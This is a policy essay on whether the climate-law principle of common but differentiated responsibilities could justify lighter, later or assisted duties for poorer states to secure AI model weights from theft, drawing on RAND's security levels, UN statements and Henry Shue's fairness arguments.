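# Common but differentiated responsibilities and the duty to secure AI model weights

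## What model weights are, and what the climate principle says

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law that all states share a duty to address a common problem, but their obligations differ. States included it in the Rio Declaration and the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and poorer states have relied on it in climate negotiations ever since.

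Artificial intelligence may raise a version of the same problem. Some AI models could help users do serious harm, and anyone who copies the file that holds such a model can run it. If states agreed by treaty to protect these files from theft, a poorer state with one on its territory would have to guard it against thieves who may work for a far richer state. Could CBDR justify asking less of the poorer state, giving it more time, or helping it pay? The answer depends partly on what these files are and partly on the exact wording of the climate principle, which is narrower than its name suggests.

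### Model weights and the permanence of theft

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent what the model knows. During training, a computer program feeds the model a huge quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. The finished numbers are the model's weights.

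The standard work on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It explained that a thief would want the weights more than any other part of the system because they are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its time) expensive. RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, it estimated that using a finished model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief with the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

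Someone who steals a model's weights makes an exact copy, so the thief and the owner can both run the model. The owner cannot recall the copy, because the thief can make more and nobody can be sure of having found them all. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in its report on published weights that running a model locally limits anyone's ability to monitor its use. It was somewhat more hopeful about legal measures such as takedown requests when a model is large or heavily used, since such models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. So authorities might hinder the use of a very large stolen model, even though they could not recover it.

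The developer's safeguards offer little protection after a theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the risks of stolen weights as comparable to those of open weights, which a developer publishes on purpose, except that stolen weights may come without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing.

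RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unreported, however, as national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

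The owner of stolen weights permanently loses control of the copy, but the copy can become less dangerous as the world changes. RAND left published models out of its analysis because securing any particular copy of a public model has no value. The same holds for a secret model once others have published something as capable. A duty to guard weights therefore gains time, perhaps a good deal of it. The duty would also mean little if a holder could escape it by publishing the weights. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit open weights. A treaty drafter would have to decide separately whether to allow publication, since a rule against theft doesn't cover it.

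### RAND's five security levels

The phrase "protect the weights" means little until somebody specifies the attacker. RAND graded protection by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand, and called the grades security levels, SL1 to SL5:

- SL1: amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers.
- SL2: professional hackers who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
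- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

The levels are cumulative, and RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply from one to the next. For each level, it listed the measures its experts considered the minimum, but it warned that these lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. A treaty that simply required "SL4" would carry over that disagreement.

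RAND's scale has nevertheless become the common vocabulary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that AI companies publish, quotes a developer that promises measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The policy contains no quantitative security thresholds, and the review gave it no credit for them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five parallel levels for the know-how behind AI systems. The comparison is useful to a lawyer because know-how is held in documents, code and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation, whereas weights form a single digital object, so an inspector can ask where the copies are.

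The most detailed successor so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), a preliminary draft that covers the top of the scale. They credit RAND with the term SL5 and build on NIST SP 800-53, an established American catalogue of security controls. The standard is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on what takes longest, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. They leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

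A "lighter" duty has to be defined against a baseline, and present practice gives no firm one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment. If a treaty required SL5 tomorrow, rich and poor states alike would be in breach.

### The wording of the climate principle

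Delegates from 178 states, by a United Nations count, adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 7 has three sentences. In the first, states undertake to cooperate "in a spirit of global partnership" to conserve, protect and restore the Earth's ecosystem. The second reads, "In view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation ..." In the third, the developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" in the pursuit of sustainable development, because of both "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

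The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), from the same year, changed the formula. Article 3(1) provides that the parties "should protect the climate system" for the benefit of present and future generations, equitably and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It therefore provides that "the developed country Parties should take the lead in combating climate change" and its adverse effects.

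These sentences contain two separate ideas. The first is past contribution, under which those who did more to cause a problem owe more towards solving it. This is the only reason given in Principle 7 for the words "common but differentiated" themselves. In the UNFCCC it moves to the preamble, where the parties noted that the largest share of historical and current emissions came from developed countries. The second is present capability, under which those with more money and technology owe more, whoever caused the problem. It appears at the end of Principle 7, among the things that developed countries acknowledge, and becomes part of the formula in Article 3(1), with the words "respective capabilities".

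For most of the climate debate, contribution and capability assigned the most responsibility to largely the same countries, because those that had burned the most coal and oil were mostly also the rich ones. But the two require different evidence. Contribution depends on a state's past conduct, and that record remains even if the state becomes poor. Capability depends only on present means, so a poor state that grows rich loses its claim to lighter duties. Anyone who wants to apply CBDR to AI therefore has to choose between them or show that both fit.

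In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that a party's obligations under the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement may differ with its economic situation, its historic contribution to emissions, and its capabilities to adapt to climate change and mitigate its effects. The court called CBDR a "cardinal principle" of the climate treaties, but held that such guiding principles "do not constitute standalone obligations" within those treaties and serve to interpret the obligations the treaties contain. On that reading, a poorer state could not rely on CBDR alone to resist a duty in a future AI treaty. The drafters would have to write any difference in duties into the text, and would need a reason specific to AI.

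The Rio Declaration applies some duties to all states alike. Under Principle 2, every state must ensure that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, with no allowance for poverty. In Principle 14, the states at Rio called for countries to discourage the relocation of severely harmful activities from one country to another. Other principles allow for differences between countries. In Principle 11, the states acknowledged that some countries' standards may impose "unwarranted economic and social cost" on others, especially developing countries, and in Principle 15 they called for each state to take precautions "according to their capabilities". Both sides of an argument about securing model weights could therefore cite the declaration.

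### Duties that follow the hazard

The main alternative to a differentiated duty is a hazard-based duty, whose strictness depends on how dangerous a thing is, not on who holds it. For example, a hazard-based rule might require the same locks on every store of explosives above a certain size, whatever the owner's income.

Let *h* be the danger of a model, *s* the circumstances of the state where its weights are stored, and *L* the required security level. Under a hazard-based duty, *L = f(h)*. Under a duty that differentiates the standard by state, *L = f(h, s)*, so two copies of the same model can require different security levels in different states.

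The AI security literature almost always ties protection to how dangerous a model is. RAND wanted protection to match the model's capabilities and risks, and suggested that a potentially risky model which nobody has yet assessed might receive strong protection by default. Thiergart and colleagues apply their draft to "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass certain capability thresholds, which the organisation that owns the model designates. A treaty could hardly copy that last feature, because each state could shrink its duty by declaring its models harmless, so the parties would have to agree on the thresholds. In what follows, "covered weights" are the weights of models dangerous enough to cross an agreed threshold of that kind, and a "weight security duty" is a state's obligation to see that covered weights on its territory are protected from theft to a stated standard.

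### How covered weights could reach a poorer state

The duty has no practical effect in a state with no covered weights to secure, and most poorer states have no frontier developer. Covered weights could still reach those states by three routes.

The most obvious case is a domestic developer, a local company or university that trains a covered model from scratch or trains a published model further until it crosses the threshold. Such a developer has its own reasons to guard the model, which represents its whole investment, but it may lack the staff to do so. From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmarks include security staff with concrete experience of sophisticated, persistent attackers, and a young firm in a small economy would have to compete for them with the richest companies in the world.

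The government may also hold a copy itself. A ministry or an army might run a model on its own machines to avoid depending on a foreign provider for sensitive work. RAND's list of settings that need protection includes this one as on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. The state must then secure the weights itself. It has no company to regulate or fine, and it is responsible for any failure.

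Finally, a foreign company may run a copy of the weights in a local data centre, to serve customers nearby or to comply with a law that keeps data in the country. The company can be far richer than the host state, so the state's poverty may have little to do with how well the weights are secured. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every facility in an SL5 network must meet all the SL5 requirements, wherever it is. The host state still matters because it controls the police, the courts and the permits. RAND warned that its analysis mostly assumed a foreign thief, and that organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically will find their weights much harder to secure.

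### The drafter's question

Imagine one covered model with two copies, one in a rich state and one in a poor state. A thief needs only one of them. The drafter has to decide whether the poorer state should owe the same duty as the richer one, a lighter one, a later one, or the same one with help. (The Paris Agreement suggests a further possibility, in which each state sets its own standard.)

The options depart from the hazard-based model to different degrees. A lighter duty lowers *L* for the poorer state for as long as the clause lasts, although its copy of the weights is just as dangerous as the richer state's. A later duty lowers *L* only until the deadline passes, after which the same rule applies to both copies. Help with the same duty does not change *L*, only who provides the money, equipment or trained staff. Someone who accepts that the danger of the weights should set the standard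 can therefore still accept differences in who provides these resources.

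## Finding out what poorer states are asking for

Anyone drafting a duty to secure model weights would want to know whether poorer states have asked for a lighter duty, a later one or help in meeting it. Between 2024 and November 2026, their governments said a great deal about AI at the United Nations but very little about protecting models from theft. Most of their requests were for a part in writing the rules (voice), the means to obtain and use the technology (access), or the money, training and institutions to build or regulate it themselves (capacity). Almost none were for lighter duties, meaning a lower standard, more time, or a standard that each state sets for itself.

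### Voice

Poorer states have good reason to feel left out. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, cites a UN tally of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in all of them, while 118, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, argued in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the growing number of high-level AI events had pushed many of developing countries' priorities to the margins. It cited the India-AI Impact Summit, the first of the AI summits to take place in the Global South, as a better example.

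AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN's General Debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have had the opportunity to shape the AI rules, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). South Africa's foreign minister wanted an African stake in the rules and linked the matter to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister objected to developing countries being "mere recipients" of other people's standards, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with the climate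 crisis in the same week, but he wanted developing nations to have an equal voice on both subjects, not unequal duties.

The dispute over voice came to a vote on 25 November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) took the count from the UN press release. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing states together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development. The United States, the European Union and Japan were among its opponents. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

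The vote is weak evidence of what poorer states would want from a security treaty, because it concerned where states should hold their discussions and the developing countries split. Paraguay voted against the draft. Mexico voted for it but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the UN's new AI bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the next round of talks.

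### Access and capacity

The fullest collective statement came from the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' main negotiating bloc at the UN. Uruguay delivered it in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in Geneva that the General Assembly created for all governments. The Group of 77 (2026) asked that capacity-building be a permanent part of international cooperation, including technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It also asked for "innovative voluntary financing", a Dialogue that leads to actual partnerships, and better coordination among UN bodies.

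Near the end of the statement, the Group recognised the importance of safe and secure AI, transparency, accountability and human oversight, and said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. This is the closest the bloc came to a position on security duties, and it matches the assisted duty. However, the Group did not mention model weights, and the financing it asked for was voluntary.

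The South Centre went further on money and technology in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for a Global Fund on AI and saying that states should mandate knowledge sharing and technology transfer. The Dialogue's two chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, used milder language. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas, none of them model theft, in which the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development when states build capacity as well as access, the persistent divides in computing power and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation.

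In November 2026, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South. They also wanted shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, so drafters may have less time than treaty negotiators usually do.

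Several of these requests, if granted, would create more places where covered weights might be held and need securing. India's foreign minister told the General Assembly that each nation had a right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models", and Mottley said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A regional pool of chips could also hold covered weights, and its members would have to decide which of them was responsible for its security. The South Centre also wanted to promote open-source AI, which normally involves publishing the weights, so a state that cared mostly about open models might see little point in a duty to secure weights against theft.

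### Lighter duties

The passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected from the September speeches contain no requests for lighter duties for poorer states, though some of the speeches sound like such requests. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate preemptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. That is an argument for light rules in every country, rich or poor. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, rejected an approach that puts risk first: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." A Nigerian negotiator might use that argument to resist an expensive security standard, but Shettima did not ask for a special standard.

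Pakistan's position bears more directly on a future clause. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". By gatekeeping he meant a few countries or companies controlling access to the technology. He was talking about the speed of development, but the objection would easily extend to security requirements. If a treaty required SL4 wherever covered weights are stored, a foreign company might decide that a data centre in Karachi was not worth the expense and serve Pakistani users from abroad. Pakistan could then use the model only on the company's terms, with no copy on its territory.

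The South Centre's request for "interoperability, not uniformity" in AI regulation comes closest to asking for a duty that each state sets for itself. It wanted each country to remain free to test approaches that suit local conditions, which for weights could mean each state choosing its own level of protection. But the request covers AI regulation in general, and the South Centre also demanded that developing countries take a substantive part in setting common safety approaches and standards. It presumably expects those standards to apply to its members.

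Singapore is a rich state, but its proposal matters here because it would borrow the legal form of the climate treaties. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan suggested exploring "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed obligations for later agreements. The 1992 climate convention is one, and it includes CBDR. Balakrishnan asked that all states have a meaningful stake, whatever their wealth or the quality of their models. But he compared the rules themselves to traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. Türkiye's president also called for a UN convention on AI.

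In the published statements, requests for help are common and well developed, while requests for exemption from security duties have yet to appear. This does not show that poorer states would accept the full duty. As far as the statements show, nobody at these meetings had proposed that a poor state should owe a particular level of protection for weights, so states had no specific duty to seek exemption from. States tend to bring up the cost of an obligation once they have seen a draft of it.

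### Who invokes the climate principle by name

The clearest use of CBDR in the AI debate comes from campaigners. Three days before the Global Dialogue opened, two networks of digital rights groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued five demands. The second, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), is to apply the principle "in international AI cooperation". According to CADE, a civil society project, the networks argue that a few actors design and control AI in a way that captures value at developing countries' expense. They wanted global support for AI infrastructure and models led by communities in the South, according to Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*.

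The demand is for access and capacity. The networks did not connect it to the security of models, and they were not asking for lax rules. In the same statement, they called for AI developers to follow the precautionary principle and for a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Their argument also uses a different sense of "contribution" from the one used for emissions. They accused the AI industry of exploiting the South's labour, minerals, energy and water, not of causing the danger. That is a contribution to inequality, and it would take a further argument to show why it should affect how well a state guards dangerous model weights.

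The World Internet Conference used a similar phrase, complaining that AI governance does not reflect "the principle of differentiated responsibility" and that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens while having little influence on decisions. It proposed sharing responsibilities according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation. This is the closest the record comes to a case for lighter duties, although it comes from an expert report and not from a government. But the same report warned that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk, which it called the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. It would also make the leading developers responsible for assessing and governing frontier models, so the responsibilities it proposes depend partly on who builds the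 dangerous models.

Chinese government statements put more weight on equality. They come closest to asking more of powerful states in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023), which calls on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. In May 2025 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, defended developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*, 2025). Neither passage contains the CBDR formula.

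In a statement on climate change, the Group of 77 stressed the importance of upholding the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, along with equity. Its AI statement asks for respect for "national circumstances", another phrase familiar from the climate talks, but does not mention the principle. The Group gave no reason. The omission may simply reflect that the Dialogue was not negotiating obligations. Another possibility is that China, which joins the Group's statements, is one of the two leading AI powers and would stand to take on greater obligations under a principle based on capability.

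The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a French-led declaration from November, sets out common responsibilities but not differentiated ones. It opens with a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, secure and widely available, and its preamble gives everyone a role in protecting their societies without distinguishing between rich and poor states.

### Weight security in proposed and existing treaties

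At least one published treaty design does deal with weights. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024). They proposed a broad convention and a first protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers by the danger they pose to the world:

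- Tier one (negligible risk): no common rules.
- Tier two (manageable risk): anyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence.
- Tier three (tolerable risk): only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Tier four (unacceptable risk): nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist.

Weight security becomes relevant at tier two, where an applicant for a licence might have to show enough cybersecurity to protect the weights from leaks or from hacking by "determined adversaries". National authorities could run the licensing under common global standards, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues did not propose to vary by a state's wealth. In the notation of the previous section, this is *L = f(h)*. The phrase "determined adversaries" leaves *L* rather open, since it could describe a criminal gang at SL3 or an intelligence service at SL5.

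An international agency could do the licensing and auditing directly in countries that had no accredited body of their own. This would help poorer states by sparing them the cost of building a regulator, but the company or ministry that held the weights would still have to pay for guards, secure hardware and trained staff. At tier three, a state's wealth would hardly matter, because the laboratory would hold the weights and its members would presumably share the cost of protecting them.

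No treaty in force appears to require states to protect model weights to a stated standard. The World Internet Conference described the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but the convention deals with AI's effects on rights and institutions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted that each party can decide how the convention applies to the private sector, where most frontier developers are. The summit declarations and company commitments on AI are voluntary.

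A duty might instead come from general international law, through the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of whether states must regulate AI, found relatively strong support for the principle but no agreement on what it demands. It may only justify states when they act, in which case a state that left covered weights unguarded would break no rule. If it instead requires states to act, poorer states might already have a claim to different treatment, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration ties precaution to a state's capabilities. But Principle 15 was written for threats to the environment, and a lawyer would have to explain how stolen model weights count as one.

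## Testing whether the reasons for unequal climate duties carry over

If a poorer state did ask for a lighter duty, it would need a reason that applies to securing model weights. Negotiators and philosophers have offered four main reasons for asking more of rich states on climate: they contributed more to the problem, they benefited more from causing it, they can better afford to solve it, and the poorest people should not have to give up essentials to help.

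Each reason for unequal climate duties might justify a lower standard of protection for AI model weights in a poorer state, or it might only justify making others pay some or all of the cost of the full standard. Either would reduce the cost to the state where the weights are stored, but only a lower standard makes the weights easier to steal.

Much of the ethical argument comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, whose *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) defended three principles of fairness between rich and poor states. He thought all three led to the conclusion that, for ozone depletion and global warming, "the costs should initially be borne by the wealthy industrialized states". This is a conclusion about *p* in the notation above.

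The climate principle may reach beyond the environment. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, listed peace, public health and terrorism among the shared risks it covers, and the theft of a dangerous model could belong on that list. But he also noted that treaties with unequal terms do not always favour the poor. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan only 315,000. Security rules that only rich states could afford to meet might also favour the stronger parties, even if the rules formally applied to everyone.

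### Contribution to the problem

Shue started from the rule, which parents everywhere teach their children, that you should clean up your own mess. In his version, a party that has taken unfair advantage of others by imposing burdens on them without their consent should carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took. Industrialised countries grew rich while damaging the atmosphere everyone shares, so they should pay more to repair it.

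Part of this applies to AI. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China rather than in poorer states, built the dangerous models. They collect the revenue, while people everywhere would be exposed to the consequences of a theft. The excuses that rich countries offer on climate are also weaker here. One is that nobody could have foreseen the damage from early factories, to which Shue replied that it would be unfair to punish the owners but fair to hold them responsible. AI developers cannot claim this ignorance, since several publish policies describing the dangers they expect from their own models. Another excuse is that today's citizens should not bear the burden of what their ancestors did. This is weaker for AI because frontier models are only a few years old and the companies that built them still exist.

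Greenhouse gases, however, had already changed the atmosphere when climate negotiations began, whereas a model that nobody has stolen has done no harm through theft. Whether a theft happens depends on how well each holder guards its copy. A poorer state that accepts a copy and guards it badly adds to the danger, so by Shue's rule it would owe something for the danger it added. We might ask the company that developed the model to pay for security wherever a copy is held, but the fact that a holder did not develop the model would be no reason for it to have weaker security.

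The law on contribution is also uncertain outside the climate treaties. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) examines how the International Court of Justice dealt with differences between states in its climate opinion. The court counted historical emissions, but Rajamani found no compelling evidence for this in the treaty texts. In discussing the general duty to prevent environmental harm, the court considered only what states are capable of. Rajamani asked whether contribution would count only for harm to the global commons, such as the atmosphere, or also when activity in one state harms another, and whether it would count for anything besides climate. The court did not settle either question. A drafter who wants AI developers' home states to bear more of the burden because they created the danger should therefore write that into the treaty.

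Assigning duties by contribution would also divide states in an unfamiliar way. China, which sides with the Group of 77, would be one of the largest contributors to the supply of dangerous models, while many rich countries have no frontier developer and would owe very little on this basis.

### Benefit received

Shue treated benefit as part of the argument from contribution. He held that rich countries had profited to the extent that their gains exceeded the costs their pollution imposed on everyone. Defenders of rich countries answered that poor countries had also gained, from medicines and other technology. Shue replied that poor countries had mostly paid for these, often by going into debt.

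That reply works less well for AI because companies publish some models, which a university in a poor country can download for free. But a duty to secure weights would not apply to published models, so this benefit has little bearing on who should pay to guard the secret ones.

For covered weights, it is more useful to ask who benefits from a particular copy. If a foreign company runs its model in a local data centre, the company takes the revenue and the host state gets some tax, some jobs and perhaps a faster service, so the company should pay for security. If a ministry runs a model on its own machines, the state gets the benefit, so the same reasoning would make the poorer state pay, even though a foreign developer created the danger. A domestic developer that trained its own covered model both created the danger and benefits most from the model, so it could ask foreigners for money only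 on the ground that its country lacks means.

In all three cases, the question is who should pay. How much anyone benefits doesn't affect how easily a thief could use the model, so I don't see how this ground could justify a lower *L*.

### Ability to pay

Shue's next principle is that when several parties must all contribute to a common endeavour, "the parties who have the most resources normally should contribute the most". This holds regardless of who caused the problem or whether the existing inequality is unjust. He illustrated it with three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each gives up a third of their income, the richest pays $3,000 and still lives comfortably, but the poorest pays $300, is left with $600 and cannot survive. Shue concluded that the rate of contribution should normally rise with a person's means.

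Security costs burden poor countries more than a flat-rate charge would, because much of the cost is fixed. A site in a small country needs as much protection as one in a large country, because it has to keep out equally capable thieves. In Shue's example of three people, a fixed charge of $300 each would take about 3% of the richest person's income, 10% of the middle person's and 33% of the poorest person's.

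Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that guarding one covered model costs $100 million a year. That is 0.5% of a $20 billion economy and 0.005% of a $2 trillion one, so the burden on the smaller economy is a hundred times heavier. If the smaller country's government collects a fifth of national income in revenue, that would take 2.5% of its revenue. A small, poor country usually has few emissions to cut, so on this point the case for helping poorer states is stronger for weights than for climate.

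However, only states with covered weights to protect bear this cost. Ten states with economies of $20 billion each could share one site for 0.05% of their national incomes. Lower local wages would reduce some costs, though probably not the cost of specialists whom foreign companies also want to hire.

The two countries in the example could also keep the full standard and share the cost. If each has one site, the total is $200 million a year. If they split it in proportion to national income, the larger economy would pay about $198 million and the smaller about $2 million, roughly 0.01% of income for each. This split satisfies a proportional version of Shue's principle without lowering *L*. Under a progressive version, the smaller country would pay even less.

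The usual objection to making the better-off pay a higher rate is that it weakens the incentive to become better off. Shue accepted this as a reason for caution, to be weighed case by case. The incentive problem for weights would be slightly different, because if others paid the whole cost of securing them, a government might invite covered models that its people had little use for, just to attract the subsidised data centres. A treaty could deal with that by limiting which sites qualify for help.

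Ability to pay can affect the standard itself through the law of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Rajamani reports that the International Court of Justice called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in deciding how much care environmental law requires, and held that developed states must meet a more demanding standard. A poor state with few inspectors might therefore have taken reasonable care even if a thief stole model weights. Of the four grounds, ability to pay best supports a lower standard.

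But the court also said that the standard depends on all the means at a state's disposal, and two of its judges warned in a joint declaration, which Rajamani quotes, that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". A government that cannot afford to guard covered weights can, at little cost, refuse to let anyone store them on its territory. No government could stop its country's greenhouse gas emissions by refusing a permit. The same difference weakens the comparison with social rights that Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) bring into the AI debate in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*. They note that poorer states cannot provide health care or social security to the same extent as richer ones, and that international law takes account of this. Every state has people who fall ill, but a state can usually choose whether to have covered weights.

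### A guaranteed minimum

Shue's remaining principle is that it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum when some people have less than enough for a decent life, others have far more than enough, and the world has plenty for everyone. He compared a treaty without such a guarantee to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help repair your leaking roof, without promising him anything to eat.

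A government that cannot supply clean water would have a strong claim under this principle. If it had to find $100 million for guards, the money might come from wells and clinics. Shue would have others pay the whole cost of its cooperation. He also thought the poorest could reasonably demand help with their own most urgent needs in return, though rich states would probably resist a security treaty that committed them to that. His position is close to the assisted duty, because he wrote that those who lack essentials "will still have to agree to act cooperatively" but "should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation".

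If the help never comes, Shue's starving man may leave his leaking roof unrepaired, and a poor state might claim the same freedom to neglect the security of its weights. The comparison is weaker here because a leaking roof mostly harms the owner of the house, while badly guarded weights are more like a fire on the poor man's land, which can spread to neighbours who are as poor as he is. Shue thought it perfectly clear that nobody may interfere with other people's ability to secure a minimum for themselves. Without the money, a poor state could fairly refuse to host covered weights or demand that their owner remove them, but it would be harder to justify keeping them unguarded.

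### Subsistence and the choice to hold weights

The arguments so far have mostly been about money, but one climate argument addresses how much risk a poor country may create. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue separated who should pay to prevent warming from how much each party may emit. For weights, the equivalent questions are who pays for security and how strict it must be.

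Henry Shue distinguishes subsistence emissions, which people need to secure their basic right to subsistence, from luxury emissions, which go beyond a minimally adequate level, according to *Prof Henry Shue* (PTRG, 2017), a report of one of his talks. He devised the distinction to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. As he recalled in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, he feared that emissions trading would price them out of energy. On this view, a family that burns coal to cook may go on emitting while a rich family has to give up its luxuries.

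If the argument carried over, it would support a lower standard for poorer states. But nobody needs covered weights on their territory to eat or keep warm. Almost every way of staying alive in a poor country produces emissions, whereas a government or company chooses to acquire a copy of a dangerous model.

A poorer state could reply that access to advanced AI is itself a development need. A country with few doctors and teachers may gain more from a capable model than a country with many, and may fall further behind if it is shut out. The reply has some basis in law, since the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986 and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also includes the right. However, Kriebitz and colleagues note that its status is more contested than that of cultural rights. The claim could also have political force. In *Can Apparent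 Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked what would happen if countries of the global South came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. They compared this with the belief that a low-carbon transition will hinder economic growth, a belief that affected climate negotiations.

Even if the need is genuine, it is a need to use a model, and a clinic in Malawi can use one running in another country. For many purposes, a less dangerous model will do. Shue later observed that non-carbon energy can now be made as affordable and accessible as fossil fuel, which makes it harder to call a given fossil emission unavoidable. Remote access could similarly make it harder to argue that a country needs its own copy of the weights.

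Access would do so only if it were reliable. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw its service, a foreign government can order it to, and some places have poor internet connections. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping reflects the fear of losing access. A state that others had cut off would have a much better claim to hold its own copy. But the most direct remedy is a guarantee that the service will continue, or a shared regional site with full protection. A lower security standard would help only by making a national copy cheaper, and it would expose the state's neighbours to the extra risk.

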